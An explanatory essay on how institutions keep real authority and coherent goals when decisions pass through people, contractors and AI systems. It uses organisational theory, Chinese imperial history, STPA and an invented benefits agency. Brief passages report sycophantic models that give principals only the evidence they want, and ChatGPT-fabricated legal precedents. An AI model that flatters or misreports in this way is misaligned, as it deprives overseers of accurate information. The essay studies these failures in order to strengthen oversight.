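# Institutional oversight and strategic coherence when people and machines share decisions

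## What distributed decision systems are and how institutions oversee them

A distributed decision system is a network of people, organisations and automated systems in which no single member makes the whole decision. Governments, armed forces, banks and large companies worked this way long before computers. The organisational scholar Herbert Simon argued in *Administrative Behavior* that almost no decision in an organisation is one person's task. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), by the philosopher Daniel Little, quotes Simon's further point that one official may carry the final responsibility, but the components of the decision can be traced through formal and informal channels to many people. Those channels now include software. Models score cases, and AI agents, which can take actions themselves to complete tasks with several steps, draft decisions or carry them out.

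In benefits administration, for example, one office writes the eligibility rules, a supplier turns them into code, a model flags possible fraud, and a caseworker receives the already flagged file and signs the letter. Who must answer for the flag depends on who runs the model. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, point out that a state that buys a fraud-detection system must oversee its supplier, while a state that builds and runs its own must answer for the decision directly.

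The international capital rules known as Basel II let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they should hold against losses. A bank's analysts built the model, its managers relied on the output, and a public regulator checked that the bank complied. Banks had to disclose their models, but according to Engin and colleagues, regulators lacked the technical capacity to tell whether the models worked as the banks said, and the consequences became visible only in the 2008 financial crisis.

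Military targeting spreads a decision even more widely. Officers choosing a target now work with decision-support systems, which gather data from satellites and other sensors, search it for patterns and sometimes recommend a course of action. Several such systems may feed one another. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) calls this "distributed agency", meaning that the capacity to decide arises from the interaction between officer and machine, and studying them separately will miss it. Integrators also shape the decision beforehand, by fitting an AI system into an existing chain of command and translating between its developers and its users. In *Integrators at War*, which is about the decision to go to war rather than targeting, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue that after a failure people tend to blame the design or the user and overlook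 the integrators.

### Authority on paper and authority in practice

Formal authority is the recognised right to make or approve a decision. Effective authority is the practical power to determine what the decision will be, for example by selecting the evidence or drafting the default. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call effective authority "real authority" and give examples of people who have formal authority without much real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose. A country's president has real authority over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

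In automated systems, a person "in the loop" must authorise each action, while a person "on the loop" supervises and may have a short time to veto. A system with nobody in either role acts on its own. These labels describe formal authority, but Bode warns that a person at the end of the process may only appear to have control. Bode notes that operators of some air-defence systems have seconds to approve the use of force.

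Institutional oversight is an institution's capacity to see what others decide in its name, to judge it, and to stop or change it. A human signature alone is therefore not enough. An institution can have one of these abilities and lack another. The Basel II regulators could see the models but could not judge them. An air-defence operator with a few seconds can stop a launch but has hardly any time to judge it. Engin and colleagues break the requirement down further into the ability to use a system, understand it, inspect it independently, contest its operator's claims, enforce rules on it and adapt as it changes. They add that much of this depends on what happens at the time of purchase, since an institution that cannot challenge a supplier's claims before signing the contract will not find it easier afterwards.

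Strategic coherence is a separate property, the degree to which the many decisions made in an institution's name together serve its stated goals. Suppose one office in a ministry shortens the claim form to speed up payment while another adds an identity check to reduce fraud. Even if each office supervises its own change well, the ministry may still fail to pay claims as quickly as it promised, and it may be no one's job to notice. When British universities began to use generative AI to prepare for the Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades their research, each chose its own approach, and Engin and colleagues report that no body was in a position to oversee the combined result.

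### Why every large institution delegates

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) lists what a perfectly rational decision would require under the classical model of choice: knowledge of every available alternative, the ability to work out the consequences of each, certainty about how to value those consequences now and in future, and a single scale on which to compare them. Nobody meets these demands. Simon uses the term "bounded rationality" for how people decide when they mean to be rational but have limited knowledge and power to calculate.

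People have ways of making hard problems tractable. They "satisfice", meaning they set a standard for what is good enough and choose the first option that meets it. They replace a large, abstract goal with a tangible subgoal whose achievement they can observe. They also divide the decision among specialists, whose work they coordinate through lines of communication and authority. Simon concluded that the elaborate organisations of modern government and business make sense only as machinery for coping with the limits of human comprehension. On this account, large organisations cannot avoid delegating. A minister who tried to decide everything personally would know too little to decide most of it well, however hard they worked.

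The same remedies create a difficulty. In 1934–35 Simon studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two bodies appeared to agree on the purpose of the programme, and Simon saw no sign of empire-building, yet they quarrelled continually over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. One saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, the other as a place where children play together with adult guidance. Neither could measure what an extra dollar would achieve on either side, so each judged by his own subgoal. A later study by Dearborn and Simon found something similar among executives who read the same business case. Those from sales and accounting saw a sales problem, while those from manufacturing saw a problem of internal organisation.

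Little thinks Simon is too optimistic about how far the machinery pulls these partial views together. Simon describes higher goals breaking down into lower ones in an orderly hierarchy, with members orienting their behaviour towards shared objectives. In Little's view, this assumes the result one would hope for. Little's own description is more modest, with organisations that are locally rational, communicate incompletely across their divisions, and are rarely coherent as a whole. Simon's own Milwaukee case gives Little some support. An institution therefore has reason to check its strategic coherence rather than infer it from the organisation chart.

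### An invented benefits agency

In an invented example, a national benefits agency decides 10,000 claims every working day. A scoring model sorts the claims, an AI agent drafts a decision on each, and 50 caseworkers approve the drafts. A private contractor maintains the software. The minister has promised payment within 14 days and wrongful refusals below 1% of claims.

Each caseworker approves 200 drafts a day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each draft in an eight-hour day without breaks. At one minute per claim, the minister would need about 167 hours to review a single day's intake. The promise on refusals covers 1% of all claims, not 1% of refusals, so it allows fewer than 100 wrongful refusals a day. If the agency refuses 2,000 claims in a day, 99 of them wrongly, it keeps the promise even though almost one in twenty refusals is wrong.

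### The principal and the delegate

Here, the minister is the principal, the party whose goals the work should serve. A delegate is a person, body or system that a principal gives power to act. Economists usually say "agent", which can be confused with AI agents. Most members of the network are both principals and delegates. The minister is also a delegate of the voters. The agency's head is the minister's delegate and the contractor's principal.

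In every such relationship, the delegate's aims differ somewhat from the principal's, the delegate knows more about the work, and finding out what the delegate has done takes time and money. A caseworker may want to clear the queue by five o'clock, and a contractor may want to renew the contract. A scoring model has no career interests, but what its builders trained it to predict can still differ from what the minister promised.

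Aghion and Tirole turned this into a small model which shows how effective authority slips away from a principal who keeps every formal right. The principal and the delegate each try to learn which of several options is best. Let p be the chance that the principal finds out, and d the chance that the delegate does. An informed principal picks her own favourite, worth B to her. An uninformed one accepts the proposal of an informed delegate, because she might do worse by choosing blindly. The delegate's favourite is worth on average only a fraction a of B to her, where a measures how closely the two sets of aims agree. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The principal's expected payoff is then

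pB + (1 − p)daB − c(p),

where c(p) is the cost of informing herself.

Suppose the head of the invented agency is choosing among possible changes to the scoring rules, with the contractor as delegate. The head studies the question properly one time in ten (p = 0.1) and the contractor nine times in ten (d = 0.9). The contractor's proposal then determines the decision in 81% of cases, although the head signs every decision. If their aims agree closely (a = 0.9), the head still gets 83% of the best possible value, before accounting for the effort of study. If their aims agree less well (a = 0.5), the head gets about 51%.

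It also follows from the algebra that the gain from looking a little harder is proportional to 1 − da, so it shrinks as the delegate becomes more capable and better aligned. A sensible principal therefore rarely checks a good delegate. The equation does not include time, but there is a danger that the agreement between their aims will weaken after the principal has stopped looking, and the principal will go on signing as before.

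Overload makes this worse because a principal with too many matters to study each one endorses proposals she would otherwise have rejected. Aghion and Tirole find that urgency and dividing authority among several superiors have a similar effect. A caseworker with 2.4 minutes for each file is an overloaded principal, and the AI agent that drafts the decisions is the delegate. Closer checking also has a drawback, because a human delegate who expects the principal to overrule the proposal has less reason to find out which option is best.

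### Police patrols and fire alarms

Scholars have long disagreed about how much control legislators keep when they delegate. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps. One assumes that expert officials will use their knowledge to mislead legislators, and concludes that to delegate is to abdicate. The other points to legislators' extensive use of oversight.

Much of the argument depends on what counts as oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the United States Congress can watch the agencies to which it delegates. In a "police patrol" system, Congress samples an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In a "fire alarm" system, it sets up rules and procedures through which citizens and interest groups can complain, and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that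 a legislature relying on fire alarms looks idle but has not necessarily lost control, because other people do much of the watching and the prospect of a complaint may itself deter officials from straying.

The argument is good, but it makes silence hard to interpret. An absence of complaints may mean that the agency behaves well or that the alarm does not work. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that the people who raise alarms are by definition affected by the agency's decisions, so a legislature cannot simply believe them. Reports deserve more trust when complaining is burdensome, when the complainant would be penalized for lying, or when the complainant is known to want what the legislature wants. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, review later work that found further problems. A watcher with extreme preferences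 may sound the alarm so often that the principal stops listening. The economist Canice Prendergast also showed that clients of an agency that hands out benefits complain when officials refuse them, but not when officials pay them by mistake.

Complaints can help the minister of the invented agency with one of her promises, but she will learn almost nothing from them about money wrongly paid. Complaints also miss some wrongful refusals, because a claimant must suspect an error and have the energy to contest it. A patrol, here an independent review of a random sample of decided claims, covers both kinds of error but takes skilled staff time. Banking and military operations need more patrols than a benefits office does, because a bank has no reason to protest when its model sets its capital too low, and people under attack can rarely file a complaint with the attacking force.

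How often institutions review a system also matters. Engin and colleagues observe that older forms of oversight were designed for separate decisions made at human pace, and that a parliament that examines an automated system once a session is reviewing a historical record. At 10,000 claims a day, the hypothetical agency could make up to 2.5 million decisions between annual inspections.

### Gradual drift and abrupt failure

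Decisions can depart from an institution's goals through gradual drift or abrupt failure. In gradual drift, small changes, each locally reasonable, slowly add up and move practice or outcomes away from the stated goal. This can happen without anyone deciding to change course. Engin and colleagues cite the well-documented case in which a change in how an organisation collects its data degrades a model's performance without anyone noticing. An abrupt failure is a large departure that appears within a short time and that investigators can date to an event.

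Sudden faults and drift call for different monitoring and different remedies. If a faulty software release makes the invented agency wrongly refuse an extra 5% of claims, that is 500 people a day, and 2,500 if the staff need a working week to find the fault. Fast alarms and the power to halt the system limit the damage, and restoring the previous release ends it. Drift might instead raise wrongful refusals from 0.6% of claims to 1.5% over eighteen months, through a dozen small adjustments that each had a good reason. An alarm set to catch sudden jumps would miss this, though the agency would have wrongly refused roughly 17,000 more people than at the old rate. To catch drift, the agency must compare samples over a long period with a fixed starting point. To repair it, staff must revisit the whole run of adjustments, since reversing the latest would barely change the rate. Officials who mistake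 drift for a sudden fault will fix only the last thing that changed. If they make the opposite mistake, wrongful refusals will pile up while they study the trend. The two can also combine, as theories of accidents stress, when slow changes leave a weakness that a single event later exposes. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment describes drift on a larger scale, in which people could slowly lose influence over states, economies and culture without any seizure of power by AI.

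## How to find out who actually decides

An institution that suspects drift, or has just suffered a failure, needs to know which part of the network produced the decisions in question. The organisation chart is a poor guide, since it records only formal authority. Effective authority leaves its traces in files, software settings and drafts. The practical method is to take one decision that has already had its effect, such as a refusal letter, a stopped payment or an air strike, and follow it backwards one handover at a time. At each handover the investigator asks:

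- Who chose the evidence that went forward?
- Who ranked it, so that some of it came first and some dropped out of view?
- Who drafted the text?
- Who set the default, meaning the outcome if nobody intervened?
- Who could have stopped the decision, and did they have the time and information to do so?

A decision may actually rest with a person, a supplier, a document or a particular version of a program. Each answer needs a supporting record, such as a log or a dated setting, because staff may simply name whoever is on the organization chart. The investigator then compares these records with the chart, and will find that some people on it had no real chance to change the result and that some who did change it are missing.

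Suppose the invented benefits agency refuses a woman's claim on the grounds that her income is too high. She has lost her job, and her file contains a letter from her former employer confirming this. The caseworker who signed the refusal had 2.4 minutes and read the AI agent's draft, which cited a tax record and two bank statements, the only documents the agent had received. A search component had ranked the seven documents in the file by their similarity to a question about income, and the employer's letter, which mentioned no sums, came fifth. An engineer at the contractor had limited the agent to three documents to keep drafting fast. The scoring model had also marked the claim as doubtful, and the contractor's project manager had configured the caseworker's screen to open doubtful claims with "refuse" already selected.

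On the chart, authority over this claim runs from the minister to the agency's head to the caseworker. The trace also includes an engineer and a project manager, neither of whom thought they were deciding anyone's benefits. The caseworker could have stopped the refusal only by opening the full file, which they had no time to do. To check whether the three-document limit mattered, the investigator can raise it to five and rerun the case. The rerun should be repeated several times because an AI agent can write different drafts from the same file. Since one trace shows only what can happen, the agency should repeat the exercise on a random sample that includes approved claims.

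### From the counter to the computer system

The shift that led to software settings deciding claims began long before AI agents. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced it through two Dutch agencies in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. They start with officials who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion to judge each case, whom the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats. In the old student grants department, officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department refused students he saw arriving by car.

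The department began to mechanise its work in the mid-1960s. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so officials' discretion gradually shrank. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A new law confirmed the change only in 1986, several years after officials had lost effective authority, and staff who typed in forms replaced the officials who had allocated grants. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. In the system-level bureaucracy that followed, students entered their own data, software handled routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff designed and linked the systems or dealt with objections.

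Traffic fines changed much faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor who learned that a road sign had been missing could reduce the fine. After that, cameras recorded the offence and a central agency's computers sent out a fixed fine. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Discretion had moved to the designers, who had to define vague legal terms and decide which systems to connect. The designers of the student finance system, for example, built their own reading of the travel expense rules into its algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. A designer's misreading applies to everyone, not just the people one official serves at a counter.

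Bovens and Zouridis see gains in this as well as losses. Officials' personal prejudices no longer affect a routine case. They also cite research which found that decisions became legally sounder when expert systems supported them fully, and that most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too much. Bovens and Zouridis write about large agencies that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases, and they leave open whether their account extends to teaching, nursing or policing.

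Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) reported in *Automated Discretion* that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Officials handled the rest, but the software largely determined which cases reached them. The decisions were also linked across agencies. A town hall's record of a birth triggered the child benefit application, and another body used the resulting decision to prepare a means-tested supplement. Tracing a decision within only one agency can therefore miss the step where an error began.

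At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers in a separate building proposed changes to the software. They had no formal power to decide and needed managers to approve each proposal, but Zouridis and colleagues found that they in effect steered much of the development. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which principals sign off on what informed delegates propose.

In the opinion article *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that a government formally delegates authority to a system's design at procurement. By the time an official reviews an output, the designers have fixed what the system optimises and how it weighs competing aims. A trace should therefore go back to the tender and the contract.

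### Decisions held in instruments

Part of a decision may lie in an object. Research on distributed cognition treats people and their instruments as one system that remembers and calculates. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* applies this idea to landing an MD-80 airliner. As the aircraft slows, the crew must extend wing panels called slats and flaps before the speed falls too low for the wing's current shape. The safe speeds depend on the aircraft's weight.

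About half an hour before landing, one pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a display, opens a booklet to the card for that weight and reads the speeds aloud. Both pilots then slide markers to those speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials, so neither has to remember them. For an aircraft of 122,000 pounds, the first marker goes at 227 knots. When the needle approaches that marker, the pilot who is flying calls for the slats and the other pilot moves the lever. The pilot gives the order, but its timing depends on the marker, which was set from a card chosen according to the displayed weight.

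This makes part of the investigator's work easier, because anyone can inspect a card or a dial, but not a pilot's memory. It also shows that a good check must give people a chance to notice an error. The two dials, spoken speeds, posted card and weight display give the crew several chances to notice a wrong card. But in the refusal at the invented agency, the caseworker and the AI agent relied on the same three documents, so their agreement proved very little.

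Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh define the limits of such a system by how its elements work together, wherever they are. By that test, the trace should include a setting on a contractor's server in another city but not a colleague at the next desk who never touches the file.

### The Chancellor Trap

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses Chinese imperial history to give the most developed recent account of how effective authority moves to intermediaries. It distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process the information that governing requires. An emperor had full *auctoritas*, but he could not observe a large territory himself or read every memorial (an official's written report to the throne), so he depended on intermediaries. Checking what they sent him took far more effort than accepting it. Niu calls this the verification gap and argues that it lets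 governing power move to the intermediaries while the ruler keeps every formal right. Niu describes three mechanisms, drawn from three dynasties, each with a counterpart in AI systems that support decisions.

In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer before the Second Emperor and called it a horse. Some officials kept silent, some agreed and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said "deer" prosecuted. On Niu's reading, he was testing loyalty, and the whole court learned that contradicting him was dangerous. Accurate reports then stopped reaching the throne. Niu compares this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for the kinds of answer human raters prefer. If raters prefer agreeable answers, the model becomes sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with users even when they are wrong. A minister who asks such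 a model why her favourite policy will succeed may receive only the evidence in its favour.

After the An Lushan Rebellion, the Tang emperors needed to send military orders faster than the civil service could manage, so they gave the task to palace eunuchs, the Commissioners for Privy Affairs. The commissioners began as messengers but gradually took control of which reports the emperor saw first and which were delayed. This let them influence his decisions without forging anything. For example, news of a famine could not affect his approval of a military campaign if it reached him after he had approved it.

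Niu compares this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software represents a question and each document in a collection as lists of numbers. It passes the few documents whose numbers are closest to the question's to a language model, which writes the answer. Users do not see the documents left out, as the employer's letter was in the invented case. Niu's real example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority's risk software, which used dual nationality as one of its signals, sent families into a harsh enforcement procedure. Officers could in theory review each file, but Niu says that in practice they could not overcome the presumption of guilt.

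Under the Ming, officials gained power over decisions by drafting them. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself, which left him with more paperwork than one person could read. A Grand Secretariat grew up to help with the work the chief minister had done. Its secretaries attached a slip with a proposed reply to each memorial, and the emperor approved or rewrote it in vermilion ink. Approving a draft took a stroke of the brush, but rejecting it meant working through the whole matter again, so the draft usually became the decision.

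AI drafting tools create the same imbalance. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Niu sees the lawyer's carelessness as only part of the explanation, since checking every citation took far more effort than accepting a fluent text.

### How far the analogy holds

The Tang and Ming mechanisms transfer well because they need only a principal with limited attention and an intermediary whose work is easier to accept than to check. Neither requires anyone to have bad intentions. Aghion and Tirole's model leads to the same result without relying on historical cases.

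The Qin court is a weaker parallel for sycophantic models, because Zhao Gao contradicted the emperor to his face and frightened third parties, whereas a sycophantic model flatters the person it serves. Niu's discussion of drafting offers a closer match. An official who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong takes the full blame, while one who follows it can blame the tool. This makes dissent risky for staff, as it was at the Qin court. An investigator can check for this risk by asking what happened to the last few staff who overrode a recommendation.

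Niu acknowledges that modern principals, unlike emperors, often submit to the intermediary willingly, for efficiency, so they may be able to renegotiate the terms. Software can also keep a full list of what did not reach the principal, a record no emperor could obtain. Niu proposes logging the documents that entered the model's working text, those the search found but excluded, and those the system cut for length, with a standard reason code for each exclusion.

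The history provides limited evidence. Niu chose the three dynasties because each isolates one mechanism, so they cannot show how often intermediaries gain power or rulers keep it. The passages Niu quotes come from histories compiled by officials of later dynasties, who may have had reasons to blame earlier courtiers. Niu's statistical test is about whether AI failures become public, not who decides. The Chancellor Trap is therefore best used as a guide to where an investigator should look.

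### Drawing the control structure

A trace follows a single decision, so safety engineers draw a diagram called a control structure to see who can correct whom across the whole system. It comes from STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of how accidents arise that the engineer Nancy Leveson set out in a 2012 book. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method for applying STAMP before an accident occurs. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that STAMP treats safety as keeping a system within set limits, because harm can occur even when no component breaks. The diagram includes software, people and organisations, and the method also works for properties other than safety.

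Analysts first list the losses that the people concerned will not accept. They then name the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions, and restate each hazard as a constraint. For the benefits agency, one loss is that an entitled person goes without money, and one hazard is that the agency refuses valid claims. The constraint is that the agency must not refuse valid claims, and must detect and reverse any such refusal. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming a component in the hazard. An analyst who writes "the scoring model fails" will tend to overlook other causes.

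Next comes the diagram, a set of feedback loops. In the loop that Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, describes, a controller takes control actions that affect a process, and feedback may come back from it. The controller has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the process, and a control algorithm, meaning its way of choosing an action given those beliefs. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, notes that accidents often occur when the process model is wrong. For the invented agency, the structure looks like this:

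| Controller | What it controls, and how | Feedback it receives | Working assumption (process model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Agency head, through targets and budget | Monthly figures on payment times and complaints | Few complaints mean few wrongful refusals |
| Agency head | Caseworkers, through quotas; contractor, through the contract | Daily decisions; share of drafts approved | Caseworkers catch bad drafts |
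| Contractor | Scoring model and AI agent, through settings and updates | Share of drafts approved | An approved draft is a correct draft |
| Scoring model and AI agent | Caseworker's screen, through scores, selected evidence and drafts | Claim files | The selected documents are the relevant ones |
| Caseworker | The claim, by approving or changing the draft | The draft and, if there is time, the file | The draft reflects the whole file |
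| Appeals tribunal | Individual refusals, by upholding or overturning them | The claimant's appeal | The appeal file is complete |

When the tribunal overturns a refusal, the claimant gets the money, but nobody tells the contractor. If caseworkers approve 98% of the model's drafts, the contractor takes this as 98% accuracy, although hurried caseworkers would approve many wrong drafts too. If the contractor then retrains the model on approved drafts, the training data will include the model's past mistakes. Sending every overturned refusal, with the tribunal's reasons, to the contractor and the agency's head would partly fix this, but they still wouldn't learn about wrong refusals that claimants never appealed.

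STPA then examines how each control action could go wrong. Thomas lists four types of hazardous action, which can all apply to the agency head's power to halt automated drafting. The head might fail to halt drafting while the model is refusing valid claims, or halt it too late. The head might halt it when the model is working properly, so that payments miss the 14-day promise. The head might also resume drafting before the contractor has fixed the fault, or long after.

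The method is less developed for systems as mixed as this one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI and notes that an AI system can be the controller or the process under control. The agency's AI agent is both, since it shapes what caseworkers do and the contractor adjusts its settings. The paper analyzes only a simple loop in daily operation and does not yet fully work out cases with several AI agents, no single controller, or people and AI sharing the controller's role. A control structure can reveal a missing path, as it does here, but a diagram with no gaps does not prove that an institution is in control.

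### Integrators in decisions to use force

A diagram of daily operation also omits the people who assemble the system. Müller and colleagues describe what these integrators do when a government brings AI into decisions on whether to go to war. Ideally, they join before a model exists, to help define the problem it should address and give developers the background they need. Later, when they fit the system into the decision process, users learn what its outputs mean. A leader may therefore receive an answer to a question that an integrator helped frame.

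Sound technology can fail when it is poorly integrated. In 1942 the Japanese navy kept using the same codeword for Midway, which let American codebreakers identify the target of the coming Japanese attack. Müller and colleagues attribute the failure to how people used the codes, and argue that better training would have led to different rules for using them.

Someone can eventually establish that a code has failed, but nobody can check a recommendation to start a war against what would have happened without the war, so an integrator's mistake may never come to light. Testing is hard too, because a system for heads of government has only a handful of users. Integrators can also influence a decision heavily without being able to block it. Politicians or senior officers can overrule them, or dismiss them if they are outside consultants, and integrators who fear this may keep quiet about defects.

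The argument rests on historical parallels and organisational theory rather than on observed decisions to go to war, so it is still unknown how much integrators shape such decisions. It fits Bode's warning that focusing on the last person in the loop draws attention away from earlier stages such as preparing the data. An investigator can look for integrators in contracts, specifications, training material and the minutes of early meetings, but identifying them does not settle who should answer for the result.

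### How maps fail

Staff workarounds rarely appear in any manual. Zouridis and colleagues report that in legally complex fields, officials can still influence a result by how they enter the facts, and they cite earlier research concluding that computers had hidden front-line discretion rather than removed it. The log of such a case shows the software applying its rules correctly. The best way to find workarounds is to watch people work, as Hutchins did on more than 100 flights, and to ask how they handle awkward cases. They will answer honestly only if admitting to a workaround carries no penalty.

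Suppliers may refuse to reveal how their software ranks or scores. The exclusion log that Niu proposes partly solves this problem, since it requires no access to a proprietary model's internals. An agency can also change one fact in a test file and see whether the result changes. The agency should secure the log and the right to run these tests in the contract. Even a complete log cannot include documents that never entered the collection, or show why the model wrote what it did from the documents it received.

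Sometimes the owner does not know the rules either. In the Dutch child benefit and tax systems, Zouridis and colleagues found the decision rules "virtually untraceable". The software had been extended over many years, some rules were built into the online forms citizens filled in, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process. In such a system, an investigator may learn more from testing many varied cases than from reading the code.

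If developers keep making small changes, a map drawn in January may be wrong by June. Each map therefore needs a date and a list of software versions, and staff should redraw it whenever the supplier, a data link, a model or a default changes. They should keep the old maps, because comparing two dated maps shows where authority has moved. Bovens and Zouridis note that in the Dutch cases, politicians and administrators approved the changes in regulations and the spending on computers, but never explicitly debated whether they wanted the resulting transformation.

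## How to state a political goal so that departures can be measured

A dated map shows who shaped an institution's decisions. To judge whether those decisions are coherent, an investigator also needs a specific goal to compare them with. "Pay people quickly and fairly" is too vague because almost any pattern of decisions fits it. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), an early framework for studying how governments carry out policy, treats implementation as starting only after an earlier decision has fixed the goals. In practice, that decision often leaves much open, because legislators who want different things can vote for the same vague goal, and a more exact one might lose half their votes.

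The study *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies* separates four kinds of vagueness. People may disagree about what the mission means, what actions it calls for, how to tell whether it is succeeding, or which goals come first. The same researchers found in earlier work that the last three kinds varied with an agency's age, its reliance on government money and whether it was a regulator. Some of the vagueness therefore seems to come with the type of agency, so better drafting is unlikely to remove all of it.

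Engin and colleagues hold that the public interest must be the primary standard for any system that governs, but they leave open whose interest counts and who determines it. An investigator cannot settle those questions either, but can ask for a written goal that someone with formal authority has accepted, and then measure departures from it.

### Rewriting the minister's promise

The minister in charge of the invented benefits agency has promised payment within 14 days and wrongful refusals of fewer than 1% of claims. Both promises contain numbers, but a caseworker can't use them to decide what to do on day 13 with a claim that lacks an employer's letter. The caseworker can meet the deadline by refusing the claim, which may be wrong, or avoid that mistake by waiting for the letter and miss the deadline.

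The minister should first write down what the promises are for, which is to ensure that people entitled to benefits receive them in time to pay for rent and food. Someone paid on day 20 has a difficult week, but someone wrongly refused gets nothing unless they appeal, which they may never do. That gives her a reason to rank avoiding wrongful refusals above speed.

A ranking is still not enough, because taken literally it would justify holding up all 10,000 of a day's claims to prevent one wrongful refusal. The minister must also decide how many delays she will accept for each wrongful refusal avoided. Suppose 500 claims a day lack a document. If caseworkers decide them at once, they wrongly refuse 60 people; if they wait up to two more weeks for the document, they wrongly refuse 10. Waiting would delay 500 people to spare 50 a wrongful refusal, or ten delays for each refusal avoided. She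 might accept ten but not a hundred. If she does not choose a limit, someone else will, perhaps the engineer who sets the model's threshold.

Santoro would class her silence as a political error rather than an administrative one such as poor calibration or badly chosen data. The distinction matters because different people have to fix each kind. A contractor can recalibrate a model but has no authority to decide how many late payments are as bad as one wrongful refusal. Santoro wants governments to restrict what a system may optimise before the system is deployed, with legislatures setting the baseline and agencies working out the details for each use.

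The next step is to set limits, which the agency must respect however good a trade looks. The 1% promise is a weak limit because, on a day with 2,000 refusals, it still allows almost one in twenty of them to be wrong. A second limit, that no more than 3% of refusals may be wrong, fixes this. An agency could also keep the two promises perfectly by approving every claim on arrival, so the minister needs a limit on wrongful payments as well.

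The agency must then decide what to count. If the 14 days start only when a file is "complete", staff can delay the start by asking for another document, so the count should start on the day the claim arrives. A refusal is wrongful if an independent reviewer with the whole file would have paid.

| Part of the goal | The agency's version | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Entitled people receive money in time to meet basic living costs | Minister |
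| Ranking | Avoiding wrongful refusals comes before speed | Minister |
| Accepted trade-off | Up to 5% of claims may take up to 28 days while staff obtain missing evidence | Minister |
| Limits | Wrongful refusals below 1% of claims and below 3% of refusals; wrongful payments below 2% of payments; no decision after day 28 | Minister |
| Observable results | Days from arrival to payment or refusal; errors that reviewers find in random samples of refusals and payments | Agency head, after telling the minister |

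The new version breaks the original 14-day promise for up to one claimant in twenty, and the minister will have to say so in public. That discomfort is probably one reason ministers prefer the vague version.

*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to examine whether competing missions should be separated, prompted by the reorganisation of American agencies after the Gulf oil spill and the housing crash. In the model, unclear priorities harm an agency's work, but separating the missions can be worse when the underlying tasks need coordination. The benefits agency looks like such a case. Giving speed to one office and accuracy to another would give each a clear goal, but the same caseworker's reading of a file determines both how fast and how accurate the decision is.

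### How much of an instruction survives

A clear goal still has to reach the people and systems that act on it. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson proposed a simple model of how much of a superior's intention is lost as it passes down an organisation. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out and extends this model. Let a be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If a is the same at every hand-off, a^k of the original intention remains after k hand-offs, and the rest is control loss. An organisation with n levels has n − 1 hand-offs.

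In the invented agency, the minister's intention passes to the agency's head, the contractor's project manager, an engineer, the AI agent and finally the caseworker before the letter is signed. Even if each of them did 90% of what the one before wanted (a = 0.9), only 0.59 of the minister's intention would remain after the five hand-offs, a loss of about two fifths.

This can happen without anyone being disloyal. Williamson drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen copies. Williamson also argued that attention is limited. An executive who takes on a new division can learn about it only by giving up some detail about the old ones, and sends each of them less detailed instructions.

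Removing levels does not always help, because each manager then has more people to supervise. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager supervises ten people, and four if each supervises five. If each step down the hierarchy preserves a share a = 0.9 of the intention, the three-level organisation keeps 0.9², or 81%. The four-level organisation does better only if closer supervision raises a above roughly 0.93.

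Calvo and Wellisz disputed the model in 1978, arguing that the length of the hierarchy does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is checking their work. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this argument, citing a later mathematical refutation, and go further than Williamson. They let the quality of communication vary over time and conclude from a simulation that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. This happens because those at the top no longer have the information to diagnose what is wrong. They rightly call this a conjecture, since a simulation is no evidence that every real organisation meets its assumptions.

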